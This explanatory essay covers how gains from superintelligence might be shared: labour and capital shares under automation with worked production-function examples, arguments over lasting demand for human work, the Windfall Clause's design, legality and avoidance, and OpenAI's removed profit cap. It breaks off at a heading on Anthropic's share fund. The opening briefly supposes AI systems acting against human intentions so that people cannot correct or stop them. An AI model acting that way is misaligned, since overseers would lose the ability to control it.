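# Sharing the gains from superintelligence, and whether control problems matter more

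## Wages, prices and profits when machines do all the work

Most people earn their share of an economy's output by working. Economists call pay for work the labour share of national income, and the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms, the capital share. In rich countries the capital share has moved between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel. If machines could do all work better and more cheaply than people, total income would be far higher, and most of it would probably go to owners as profit, interest and rent.

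Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at practically all intellectual work and, once it has capable robots to direct, at practically all physical work too. Full automation means that machines can do every job, so production no longer needs human labour. Either could come first. Machines no cleverer than an average person could bring about full automation if they were cheap and numerous enough, and a superintelligence might exist for some years before anyone had built enough robots to do all the physical work.

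Ownership of capital is much more unequal than pay, which raises the question of how people could share the gains. A second question is whether there would be any gains under human control to share. If people lose control, meaning that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, then owning stock or passing tax laws may no longer give anyone a share. Some people therefore make the control-first argument, which is that preventing loss of control matters much more than deciding how to divide the gains.

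### Complements and substitutes

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) notes that output in advanced countries has grown about twenty-fold since the Industrial Revolution and that wages have risen in parallel. The owners of machines have therefore not taken all the gains, even though machines have multiplied for two centuries. The usual explanation is that machines and workers have been complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other. Trammell and Patel use the example of hammers. A third hammer adds little while people have two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less, and the workers who can swing them earn more. A hammer that swung itself would be a substitute for workers, and a growing number of such hammers would compete with them.

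Economists express this with a production function, a formula that gives output for any quantity of inputs. The standard one for this purpose is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and r sets how easily one input can stand in for the other. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − r). It measures by what percentage firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Below 1, capital and labour are complements in the sense that matters here; above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula turns into the older Cobb-Douglas function, in which capital always receives the fraction a however much of it there is. That fixity was a defect, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains, because it ruled out by construction any technology that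 benefits capital at labour's expense.

In competitive markets each input earns what its last unit adds to output, which makes the capital share

aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r].

Take a = 0.3 and start with one unit of capital per worker, so that the capital share is 30%. Now let capital per worker rise 100-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r = −1 and K^r shrinks to 1/100, so the share is 0.003/0.703, or about 0.4%. A hundred machines together earn about a fiftieth of what a single one earned before. If the elasticity is 2, then r = 0.5 and K^r grows to 10, and the share is 3/3.7, or about 81%. The same sum for two further values, and for output and wages, gives this:

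| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after the rise | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.4 times the start | 2.0 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30% | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 81% | 13.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 30.7 times | unchanged |

With an elasticity of 2, labour's share falls from 70% to 19%, but output grows so much that the wage nearly quadruples (last column). Labour's share can therefore collapse while wages rise, yet when people argue about automation, often some mean a collapse in labour's share and others mean a collapse in wages.

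The evidence mostly suggests that capital and labour have been complements in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found it a very robust result, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average reported elasticity was 0.9, close enough to 1 to justify using the Cobb-Douglas function, but it fell to 0.3 after adjusting for publication bias and two common choices of method. The Czech National Bank's plain-language article on this research, *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?*, treats it as established, after half a century of work, that capital and labour are complements. Less direct evidence is that the capital share has stayed roughly constant for centuries, and that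 inventors mostly try to save labour, which would be odd if labour were not the bottleneck. The best-known dissenter is Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) treats the two as substitutes already. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but they expect capital and labour to become substitutes in the future.

They can hold both views because none of these estimates covers a machine that needs no operator. The studies measure how firms replaced people with looms, lorries and computers, all of which somebody had to run. Korinek writes the production function of a fully automated economy as Y = A F(K, L + M), where A is technology and M is the stock of computing power and robots that can do what workers do. Because M is added to L, each new robot is in effect another worker, and human work loses the scarcity that made it valuable. He compares this with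 pre-industrial farming societies, where land was scarce, the population grew until work earned only bare subsistence, and landowners held the valuable resource.

In Restrepo's (2025) model in *We Won't be Missed*, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power that could reproduce the work, meaning what that computing power would earn in its best other use. No firm would pay an accountant more than it costs to run the accountant's replacement. Labour's share of national income converges to zero in the model because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not.

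The speed of automation matters as well as the endpoint. Korinek summarises simulations he made with Donghyun Suh that vary only how hard the hardest human tasks are for machines. If machines can never do some tasks, output grows at about 2% a year and wages keep up. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18% a year. If they need only five years, the collapse begins in year three. In a fourth run, machines quickly take over a large batch of tasks and then progress stalls, and wages fall but later recover. These results depend on chosen assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show that wages can fall well before every job is automated, and that a fall need not be permanent.

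### Cheap goods and large profits

Cheap goods and rich machine-owners can each occur without the other. If many firms can hire the same AI systems and robots, they can undercut each other until prices fall to roughly the cost of production, including a normal return on investment. Buyers then get most of the benefit. Profits well above that normal return require something that stops rivals from catching up, such as market power, which a patent or trade secret can give, or ownership of an input that others cannot easily reproduce.

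Chips, energy and land are the usual candidates for such an input, and they differ in how long their owners' advantage lasts. When Korinek wrote in 2024, one of Nvidia's leading chips cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make anything like it. He expected the same computing power to cost much less within a few years. A chip shortage can make chip owners rich until production meets demand, but land can't be manufactured, so landowners' advantage could last longer.

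The standard estimate of how much innovators have gained from their innovations comes from the economist William Nordhaus. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his paper, gives his estimate that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations after the Second World War. They kept about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired, imitators arrived and better products appeared. Nordhaus applied these estimates to the internet boom, when the stock market value of computer, software and telecommunications firms rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. That rise would have made sense if the firms could keep 90% of the gains they created, but on his estimates the gains were worth about $400 billion to them.

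If AI followed that pattern, super profits would be small and its users would get nearly all the gains. It might not, because the 2.2% is an average over very different industries. Nordhaus expected drug makers with strong patents to keep far more than weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public. An AI developer might resemble a drug maker if the next competitive system costs more than most rivals can raise, or if its methods stay secret. Trammell and Patel expect technology that is valuable partly because outsiders cannot inspect it to make up a growing share of firms' value. However, information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, as NBER notes, and AI systems able to do research could presumably help rivals reproduce a developer's product. Super profits could then erode by more than 20% a year.

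A more basic difference, which does not depend on market power, is that Nordhaus measured only the profit above a normal return. Owners of ordinary machines receive the normal return even in perfect competition, and under full automation that return could be almost all of national income. The 81% in the worked example is for competitive markets in which no firm earns more than a normal return. So even with low prices, fierce competition and modest profit rates, nearly all income could still go to people who own capital. Low prices would help people who own none only if they had some money to spend.

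### What stays scarce

Korinek disputes the common Silicon Valley idea that advanced AI will make everything so cheap that money stops mattering. He argues that who gets what depends on relative prices, meaning the price of one thing in terms of another, and these cannot all fall together. If computers, robots and human work become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food, an hour's wage buys less of all three. This would hurt people who live on wages, since robots and data centres would add to demand for the same land and electricity.

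Things that machines cannot multiply are likely to hold their price. Land is the clearest example, followed by energy and raw materials, though better technology (skyscrapers, perhaps nuclear fusion) lets people get more from all of these. Original works of art stay scarce because people care that they are originals, even when a copy looks the same. Patents and copyrights can keep ideas and medicines expensive, though legislators could change those laws.

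*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's essay for the research organisation Forethought, adds goods whose value lies in having more of them than someone else, such as lawyers, weapons, advertising and cybersecurity. Abundance does not satisfy demand for these goods. If both sides of a lawsuit double their legal effort, neither is necessarily closer to winning, and both may want to double it again. Some other wants also have no obvious limit, such as extra years of life and, for some donors, the good that more money could do. However rich people become, their days stay the same length, and everything they might enjoy competes for that time. Being with another person takes up both people's time.

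In a very rich economy, money could matter less for comfort than it does now and more for influence. A small income may well cover good food, shelter and medicine, and the difference between a moderate fortune and an enormous one would hardly show in daily comfort. But people without wages or assets might not have even a small income. Homes by the sea, energy for projects and the better lawyers would also still have to be allocated. As long as many different owners trade with one another, prices will largely determine who gets them, and people with more to spend will get more of what they want.

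### Economists who expect human work to keep its value

Several economists base a more hopeful forecast on demand for human company. Imas gives the fullest version in *What will be scarce?*, where he expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector. In an interview with Patel, he defined this as goods and services for which a human's involvement is part of the value. His main examples are care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and the arts. He notes that Starbucks has long been able to automate coffee making and tried to do so, but then decided this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas per shop.

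Imas argues from the history of farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines made food cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things, which created jobs for former farm workers. Imas relies on a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes, which change what people want to buy, and only about a quarter to changing prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services very cheap, spending should shift in the same way towards work that people value because a person does it.

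Imas also uses experiments to explain why the demand would be hard to satisfy. In work with Kristof Madarasz, the amount participants would pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that a random subset of people could not have it. In a study with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and an AI-made print by 21%. This is decent evidence that people like exclusive things and find human work more exclusive. It is weaker evidence about national income, because bids on a single print don't show how an entire society would spend fifty times its present income. The farming precedent is also limited, because displaced farm workers found factory and office jobs that machines could not yet do. Under full automation, the only remaining source of jobs would be the preference for a human provider. Imas accepts that labour's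 total share may well shrink and claims only that it will stay substantial. He thinks his account fits rich countries better than poor ones that live by producing commodities.

Trammell has shown how little preference for human work the hopeful case requires, before explaining why he doubts it all the same. Suppose that people's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so nobody in this economy is sentimental about human labour. Hold L at 1 and let K grow. Prices follow the value of the last unit that people consume, and from this one can calculate labour's share of spending: about 9% when K is 1, about 52% when K is 5 and about 99% when K is 10. Once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, another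 doubling adds next to nothing, the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity grows, and spending drifts to the one thing that has not become plentiful.

Trammell argues in the Forethought essay that natural resources, patented goods, and the weapons and lawyers of rival parties could absorb spending just as well as human services could. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American output, while the arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1%, and wages in that second group come to less than 0.6%. People also have limited time. An hour with a human performer is an hour away from something that may be better in every respect except that no human made it, and few people would go back to riding slow horses even if the ride were free. He concludes that the labour share will probably approach zero, though he calls his case a collection of arguments of varying rigour.

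Albrecht (2026) raises a different objection in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* He accepts that the capital share may rise but denies that it must reach 100%. He argues that labour's share vanishes only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital grows forever relative to labour, and that both conditions are demanding. Capital can keep growing this way only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value plus the return savers demand. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to return 33% a year, however many already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

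Obsolescence is a weaker limit than this suggests. A chip loses value largely because the same money now buys a better one, so the total capability of the machine stock can keep growing while each investor's equipment ages. Limits on land and energy, which Albrecht also mentions, look more serious, but they would direct income to the owners of those resources and not obviously to workers. His intermediate outcome, a capital share of 80%, is hardly reassuring for people who live on wages, because it leaves 20% of income for labor, which receives 60% or more today.

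*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports a milder result. In its simulation, the labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles between about 40% and 60%, depending on how many new tasks for people replace the ones machines have taken over. Such tasks did appear after earlier waves of automation. Under full automation, however, machines can by definition do the new tasks too, so the simulation describes an economy that is only partly automated.

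Some of the disagreement is about jobs and some is about shares of income, and Restrepo's model covers both. Machines may never take over much present-day work because it is not important enough to justify the computing power, as Fortune (2026) reported in an article on his research. People would keep those jobs while their share of total income went to zero. The argument from comparative advantage has the same limit. It holds that people and machines will always differ in what they do relatively well, so some trade will always benefit both. Korinek answers that this guarantees a gain from trade, but not how large the gain will be. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in something, yet their economic value fell. He lists eight reasons why some human work would survive, including slow adoption, laws that require a human judge, sport, religion and the need for people to decide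 what AI systems ought to value. He expects most of these reasons to weaken with time.

The hopeful forecasts therefore depend on one empirical guess, that buyers will still want humans to provide much of what they consume even when machines are better and nearly free. Nobody has data from an economy anywhere near rich enough to test it. Even if the guess is right, the income might not spread widely. Trammell points out that a few celebrated entertainers could keep the labour share high on their own while typical wages shrank to a tiny fraction of output.

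### Forms of transfer

If wages carry less of national income to people, something else has to carry it. The main proposals are these:

- A Windfall Clause is a binding promise by AI firms to give away part of any profits that reach a sizeable fraction of world output.
- A company share fund holds stock that an AI firm or its owners have set aside for wider benefit.
- A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public services or for payments to citizens.
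- Universal basic capital is a grant of income-producing assets, such as shares, to every citizen.
- Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone.
- A worldwide capital tax is a levy on wealth, or on the income from it, that all countries charge together so that owners cannot avoid it by moving their assets.
- Transfers between countries are payments from the states where AI income arises to states that receive little of it.

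Universal basic income distributes money, so it needs one of the other proposals, or an ordinary tax, to raise that money. The other proposals draw on different kinds of income. A capital tax and a fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market both collect from normal returns as well as super profits. A Windfall Clause collects only if an individual firm becomes enormously profitable. If thousands of competing firms owned the machines and each earned a normal return, the capital share could approach 100% without any firm owing a payment under the clause.

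## The Windfall Clause: a contract to give away extreme profits

The Windfall Clause comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Windfall Clause*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Bostrom argued that people should develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in line with widely shared ethical ideals, which he called the common good principle. He thought companies could accept this and still make money. Shareholders would keep profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and all of humanity would share the rest equally. States could make a similar promise about their national output. Bostrom expected the promise to cost a firm almost nothing, because any given firm was very unlikely to reach the ceiling. He hoped the commitment would start as voluntary and later become law.

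Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, liked the idea but did not pursue it for some years. Cullen O'Keefe, an intern there in 2018, said in a podcast interview that they held off because they were unsure whether company directors could lawfully sign such a promise, given their duties to shareholders (Future of Life Institute, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, 2020). O'Keefe looked into it and concluded that directors could. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues then worked out what a company might sign. By the time the report came out, O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which was one of the report's funders.

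### Who signs and what they would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies because they lead AI development, although a state or a university could make the same promise. The company signs a contract with a distributor, a body that receives the money and uses it for people in general. Ideally, the company signs long before it has any serious prospect of a windfall. It owes money only if its annual pre-tax profit exceeds a certain fraction of gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries.

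A fixed dollar ceiling, like Bostrom's trillion, could soon be too low to single out extreme profits. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy grows at 18% a year. At that rate it would be 27 times as large after twenty years, and a trillion-dollar profit would be about the same share of it as $36 billion is now. Measuring profits as a share of the world economy avoids this problem.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below as an illustrative starting point. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The two right-hand columns apply the rates to a world economy of $268 trillion, the OECD's forecast for 2060 in 2010 dollars. The $5 trillion profit is an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, and the $40 trillion column is calculated from the same rates.

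| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit in this band | Owed on a $5 trillion profit | Owed on a $40 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion | $4,824 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $6,600 billion |
| Total | | $488 billion (9.8% of profit) | $11,448 billion (28.6% of profit) |

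Companies are still far from the higher bands. In 2018 Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product and would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm above 0.1%, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had passed 1%. In late 2024 the world's most profitable company was several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% line, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*.

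The 1% rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The main purpose of these small early payments is to get the distributor running while little is at stake. They would also make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant the promise seriously. Each higher rate applies only to profit above its threshold, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. Under Bostrom's version, by contrast, a firm at the ceiling would gain nothing from additional profit.

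The $488 billion would be an enormous charitable gift, but if ten billion people shared it equally, each would get only about $49 a year. The $11.4 trillion from the larger firm would give each person about $1,145. The clause could therefore replace a meaningful part of people's wages only if one company's profits were a far larger share of world output than any company's have ever been.

The sums also depend heavily on how many companies share the profits. One firm earning 10% of gross world product would owe about 1.8% of it. Ten firms earning 1% each would make the same total profit but owe only 0.09% between them, a twentieth as much. The clause therefore suits a future with one overwhelmingly dominant AI company.

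### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three bodies that could distribute the money. In a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to whatever improved people's lives most per dollar. A Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary, and its trustees would pay the money out or invest it for later. The oversight board of an AI for Good Fund would finance specialist teams, in areas such as health or infrastructure, to pursue the United Nations' development goals with AI.

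Distributing the money both efficiently and fairly is hard. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, finds that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than handing out cash, which favours letting experts choose how to spend the money. But nobody elected the experts, and people in richer countries might resent a fund that spent almost everything elsewhere. A trust gives everyone a claim, but it pays a banker in Zurich as much as a farmer in Malawi. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has worked on a version that would start with the most economically vulnerable people and aim for an income floor for everyone. In late 2024 it was moving this work into a separate organisation.

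Whoever ran such a fund might control more money than most governments, and could waste it or favour their friends. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring several managers to approve each grant, barring managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries, and letting the public elect some of the decision-makers. They also borrow a proposal for "contract plaintiffs", outsiders with a contractual right to monitor a charity's managers and sue them for misusing funds. In the United States, usually only state attorneys general can bring such cases, and they have little incentive to do so.

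These rules are sensible for a large foundation, but nobody knows how well they would work for a body that gave away half a trillion dollars a year. They also give the public no say over the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their clause shares the profits but leaves control with the company. Even if the distributor receives stock, it is non-voting stock.

### Why a company might agree

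Signing is cheap as long as a windfall is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. They take off 10% for each year of waiting, roughly the return that investors in internet software firms want. The payments then have a present value of about $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them costs $649 million. (The more usual method, which divides by 1.1 for each year, would put the cost at about $1.1 billion.) The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead Sciences, gave away $414 million that year. All these amounts are in 2010 dollars.

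In return, the company might gain goodwill from customers and staff. AI researchers are scarce, and some have protested against their employers' projects, so a public promise might help with recruitment. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. This is weak evidence that engineers would accept less pay because their employer had promised donations that could be decades away.

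Fear of governments may be a stronger motive. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much from uranium in the Belgian Congo that it worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, which the governor turned down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. An AI company might likewise hope that promising in advance to share its profits worldwide would make states slower to tax or seize it.

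The promise becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely. If the same firm had a 20% chance of a windfall beginning in ten years, signing would cost it about $340 billion by the same method. The companies whose signatures would matter most therefore have the most to lose by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this and even treat a signature as evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. For this reason, they urged companies to sign early. They were writing nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT, and a leading developer would presumably now put its chances of a windfall well above 1%.

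### Whether company law allows it

Directors must act in the interests of their company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that promising away hundreds of billions of dollars need not breach that duty. They focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and under a doctrine called the business judgment rule, its courts rarely second-guess directors' decisions, even when the benefit to the company is uncertain or intangible. The courts expect gifts to be reasonable in size, and have used the tax code as a guide, which lets companies deduct gifts worth up to 10% of taxable income. The $488 billion payment would fall just within that limit, but the $11.4 trillion payment would be nearly three times the limit.

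The argument therefore depends on when a court assesses the cost. O'Keefe and colleagues hold that it should consider the expected cost at signing, which is small, rather than the eventual cost. They compare the clause with stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which was worth about $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him over $5.3 billion. That would have been an absurd salary for such a small company, but nobody knew at the time that the options would be worth so much.

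A shareholder who objected would probably have to sue within three years of the signing, since Delaware courts count from the original decision rather than each later payment. *The Windfall Clause* also expects courts to protect an innocent distributor with a contractual right to the money. It says Chinese law looks promising too, because it instructs companies to bear social responsibilities, but stresses that none of the paper's authors is an expert on Chinese law.

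This argument is reasonable, and O'Keefe and colleagues found that no American court had struck down a corporate gift in the handful of modern challenges they identified. But the precedents involve much smaller sums. The only Delaware case on the permissible size of a gift involved donations to a museum. The parties disagreed about whether these came to 7% of the company's income or more than 15%, and the court approved a settlement without deciding. The legal argument is also weakest for the companies closest to a windfall, because their directors could not plausibly describe the expected cost as small.

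### Avoiding payment

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would try hard to avoid paying. It might book its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed, pay the money to shareholders first, or sell its AI to another firm. O'Keefe and colleagues address each of these. The contract can bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Paying shareholders first would be illegal, because a company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends. If the company sold its AI, the sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe a share of it.

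The answer about sales works for a company already earning a windfall, but less well for one that sells its system early. Suppose a developer sold a promising system for $200 billion in the 2060 economy, before anyone knew how valuable it would become. The price would be below 0.1% of gross world product, so the developer might owe nothing, and a buyer that had not signed would owe nothing later. A company could also spend its revenue on research and computing power so that it reported little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues mention needless capital spending as a risk and leave the accounting rules for future work. They suggest that basing payments on a company's stock value would be harder to manipulate, though the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

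Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubts that careful drafting can overcome such strong incentives. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a critique from 2020, he calculates that a firm with $11 trillion in annual profit could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. He adds that big internet companies already pay hardly any tax. His figure fits a clause like Bostrom's, which takes all profit above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative rates, the same firm would owe about $1.7 trillion in the 2060 economy. It would have less reason to fight the clause, but that sum could still fund a very large legal effort.

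O'Keefe and colleagues would make the company pay the distributor's legal fees and would choose courts in countries with reliable legal systems. They also suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that might help the company in court. A single fund would at least have a strong reason to sue, unlike individuals with $49 each at stake.

All of this assumes that a court could do something useful about a breach. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay from a project on seven common-law jurisdictions that its author shelved in 2023, argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise. A firm that earned several percent of world output could also try to bribe or threaten the people who make and enforce the law. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that this could happen and that no contract can ensure the rule of law survives.

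### Companies that don't sign

The clause could also hurt a company long before it owed much, if investors preferred rivals that had not signed. A former equity analyst who posts as Larks raised this problem in comments on *FHI Report*, O'Keefe's 2020 summary for the EA Forum. If an investment returns an attractive 20% before tax, an investor who loses about 25% of that to tax and 50% to the clause keeps only 5%, which is too little for a risky project. The 50% rate is the top one and applies only to profits above 10% of gross world product. At the 20% rate, the investor would keep 11%, but could still get 15% from a similar company that had not signed.

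O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a signatory could raise money by issuing new shares with a better claim on windfall profits than the distributor has. Larks replied that this would make the clause easy to escape. The three founders of a new company could sign it, then sell exempt shares to investors and pay their staff in more of them. By the time the company was large, the clause might apply to about 1% of it. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation, but thought the benefits probably outweighed this. He also reported later advice that the company should issue special shares when it signs and have a trust hold them. These shares would be last in line for payment and worth little at first.

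If careful companies signed the clause and reckless ones did not, the reckless ones might raise money more easily, which could affect how companies race to develop AI.

### Whether a tax would do better

Governments could tax every company, including those that refuse to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues say that taxation has more democratic legitimacy and might be harder to avoid, and that their clause could not override it. They defend the clause partly because a company can sign it without waiting for any legislature. They also point out that a national tax would mostly benefit people in the country that collects it, and the leading AI companies are in a few rich countries. If states ever agreed on a well-designed global tax, O'Keefe and colleagues would let it replace the clause.

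The argument about poorer countries is the stronger one. At the current American corporate tax rate of 21%, a profit of $5 trillion would produce $1.05 trillion in tax, more than twice what the clause would raise, and the company would have to pay it. But Congress would decide how to spend the money, and people in Bangladesh or Nigeria would probably receive very little of it, so the clause could do more for them even though it would raise less.

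A company might sign the clause partly to avoid higher taxes. In the discussion of *FHI Report*, Larks objected that the report describes the clause both as an addition to taxes and as a way to prevent them. O'Keefe replied that both are possible, since a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing but may make it less inclined to. If the clause does discourage taxes, it could reduce the total that people receive. For example, if it raised 9.8% of a company's profit but persuaded a government to drop an extra tax of 20%, there would be less money to share, although more of it might go to people in other countries.

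No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's share fund are separate arrangements with different terms. By O'Keefe and colleagues' 2020 estimates, a signatory would have gained goodwill immediately and owed money decades later, if ever. Perhaps nobody pressed the companies hard enough to sign, or perhaps their managers already thought the chance of extreme profits was above 1%.

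## OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's share fund

Two leading AI developers have promised to share their gains. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited how much its investors could earn and promised any profit above that limit to a nonprofit. It later removed the limit and gave the nonprofit a large shareholding instead. In 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, put about 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit.

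Unlike the Windfall Clause, neither promise depends on profits reaching a fraction of world output. World GDP was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so under the clause's illustrative brackets a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $118 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

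### OpenAI's limit on investors' returns

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted, so they created a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. In its announcement, OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

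An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. Very few investments return a hundredfold, so the limit would cost investors little unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. OpenAI had that possibility in mind when it wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

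Bostrom had reasoned similarly about his trillion-dollar ceiling, but OpenAI tied its limit to the amount invested, so the nonprofit's share depended on how much money the company raised. For each extra $1 billion that OpenAI accepted at the 100-fold limit, investors could receive up to another $100 billion ahead of the nonprofit.

OpenAI could also change the limits. The Economist reported in 2023 that the company had agreed to raise them by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the original investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years and 1,540 times after fifteen.

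By 2024 investors wanted no limit. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI that October could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave the company's own reason in a May 2025 letter to staff, arguing that the capped structure made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He has a fair point about how much the nonprofit could expect, since competition might keep profits below the limits. But this is a weaker reason for removing the limits, because they don't reduce investors' returns if no investor reaches them.

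### The foundation's shares and warrant

OpenAI originally planned to end its nonprofit's control of its for-profit company. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, it agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring was completed on 28 October 2025 and made the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

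The foundation received about 26% of the shares, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The foundation's percentage will shrink if OpenAI sells new shares to others, but its stake gains value as the company does. For every $1 trillion OpenAI is worth, a 26% stake is worth $260 billion.

The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI called the additional stake significant but did not give the number of shares in its announcement, so outsiders could not calculate what the warrant might be worth.

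### What a $100 trillion company would pay

Suppose OpenAI could eventually pay its owners $100 trillion. Under the old limits, the nonprofit would have received whatever remained after investors and employees were paid. Assume that investors had put in $50 billion and that every dollar carried the 100-fold limit. This probably overstates the investors' share, because OpenAI intended later limits to be lower, and it leaves some room for employees' stakes. Investors and employees would then receive $5 trillion, and the nonprofit would receive the other $95 trillion. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit instead gets $26 trillion, plus whatever the warrant brings.

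The table repeats the calculation for smaller companies. It assumes that investors are paid in full before the nonprofit receives anything, and it leaves out the warrant and any later share sales. The last column applies the reported 20% annual rise for 15 years, which increases the amount owed to investors from $5 trillion to $77 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with fixed limits | With 26% of the shares | With limits that rose for 15 years |
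|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion | $0 |
| $5 trillion | $0 | $1.3 trillion | $0 |
| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $0 |
| $100 trillion | $95 trillion | $26 trillion | $23 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with shares as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $6.8 trillion. Above that, the fixed profit limits would have given it more, and the gap soon becomes very large. The restructuring therefore left the nonprofit much better off if OpenAI has ordinary success, but much worse off in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the limits, which is also when wages would be most likely to collapse.

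However, the old arrangement was less generous than its reputation suggests if the profit caps were going to rise by 20% a year. After 15 years of such increases, the nonprofit would have received less from a $100 trillion company than it would from 26% of the shares. People who say that OpenAI took tens of trillions of dollars from the public assume that the company would reach such a value quickly or that its directors would have kept the original caps.

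### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

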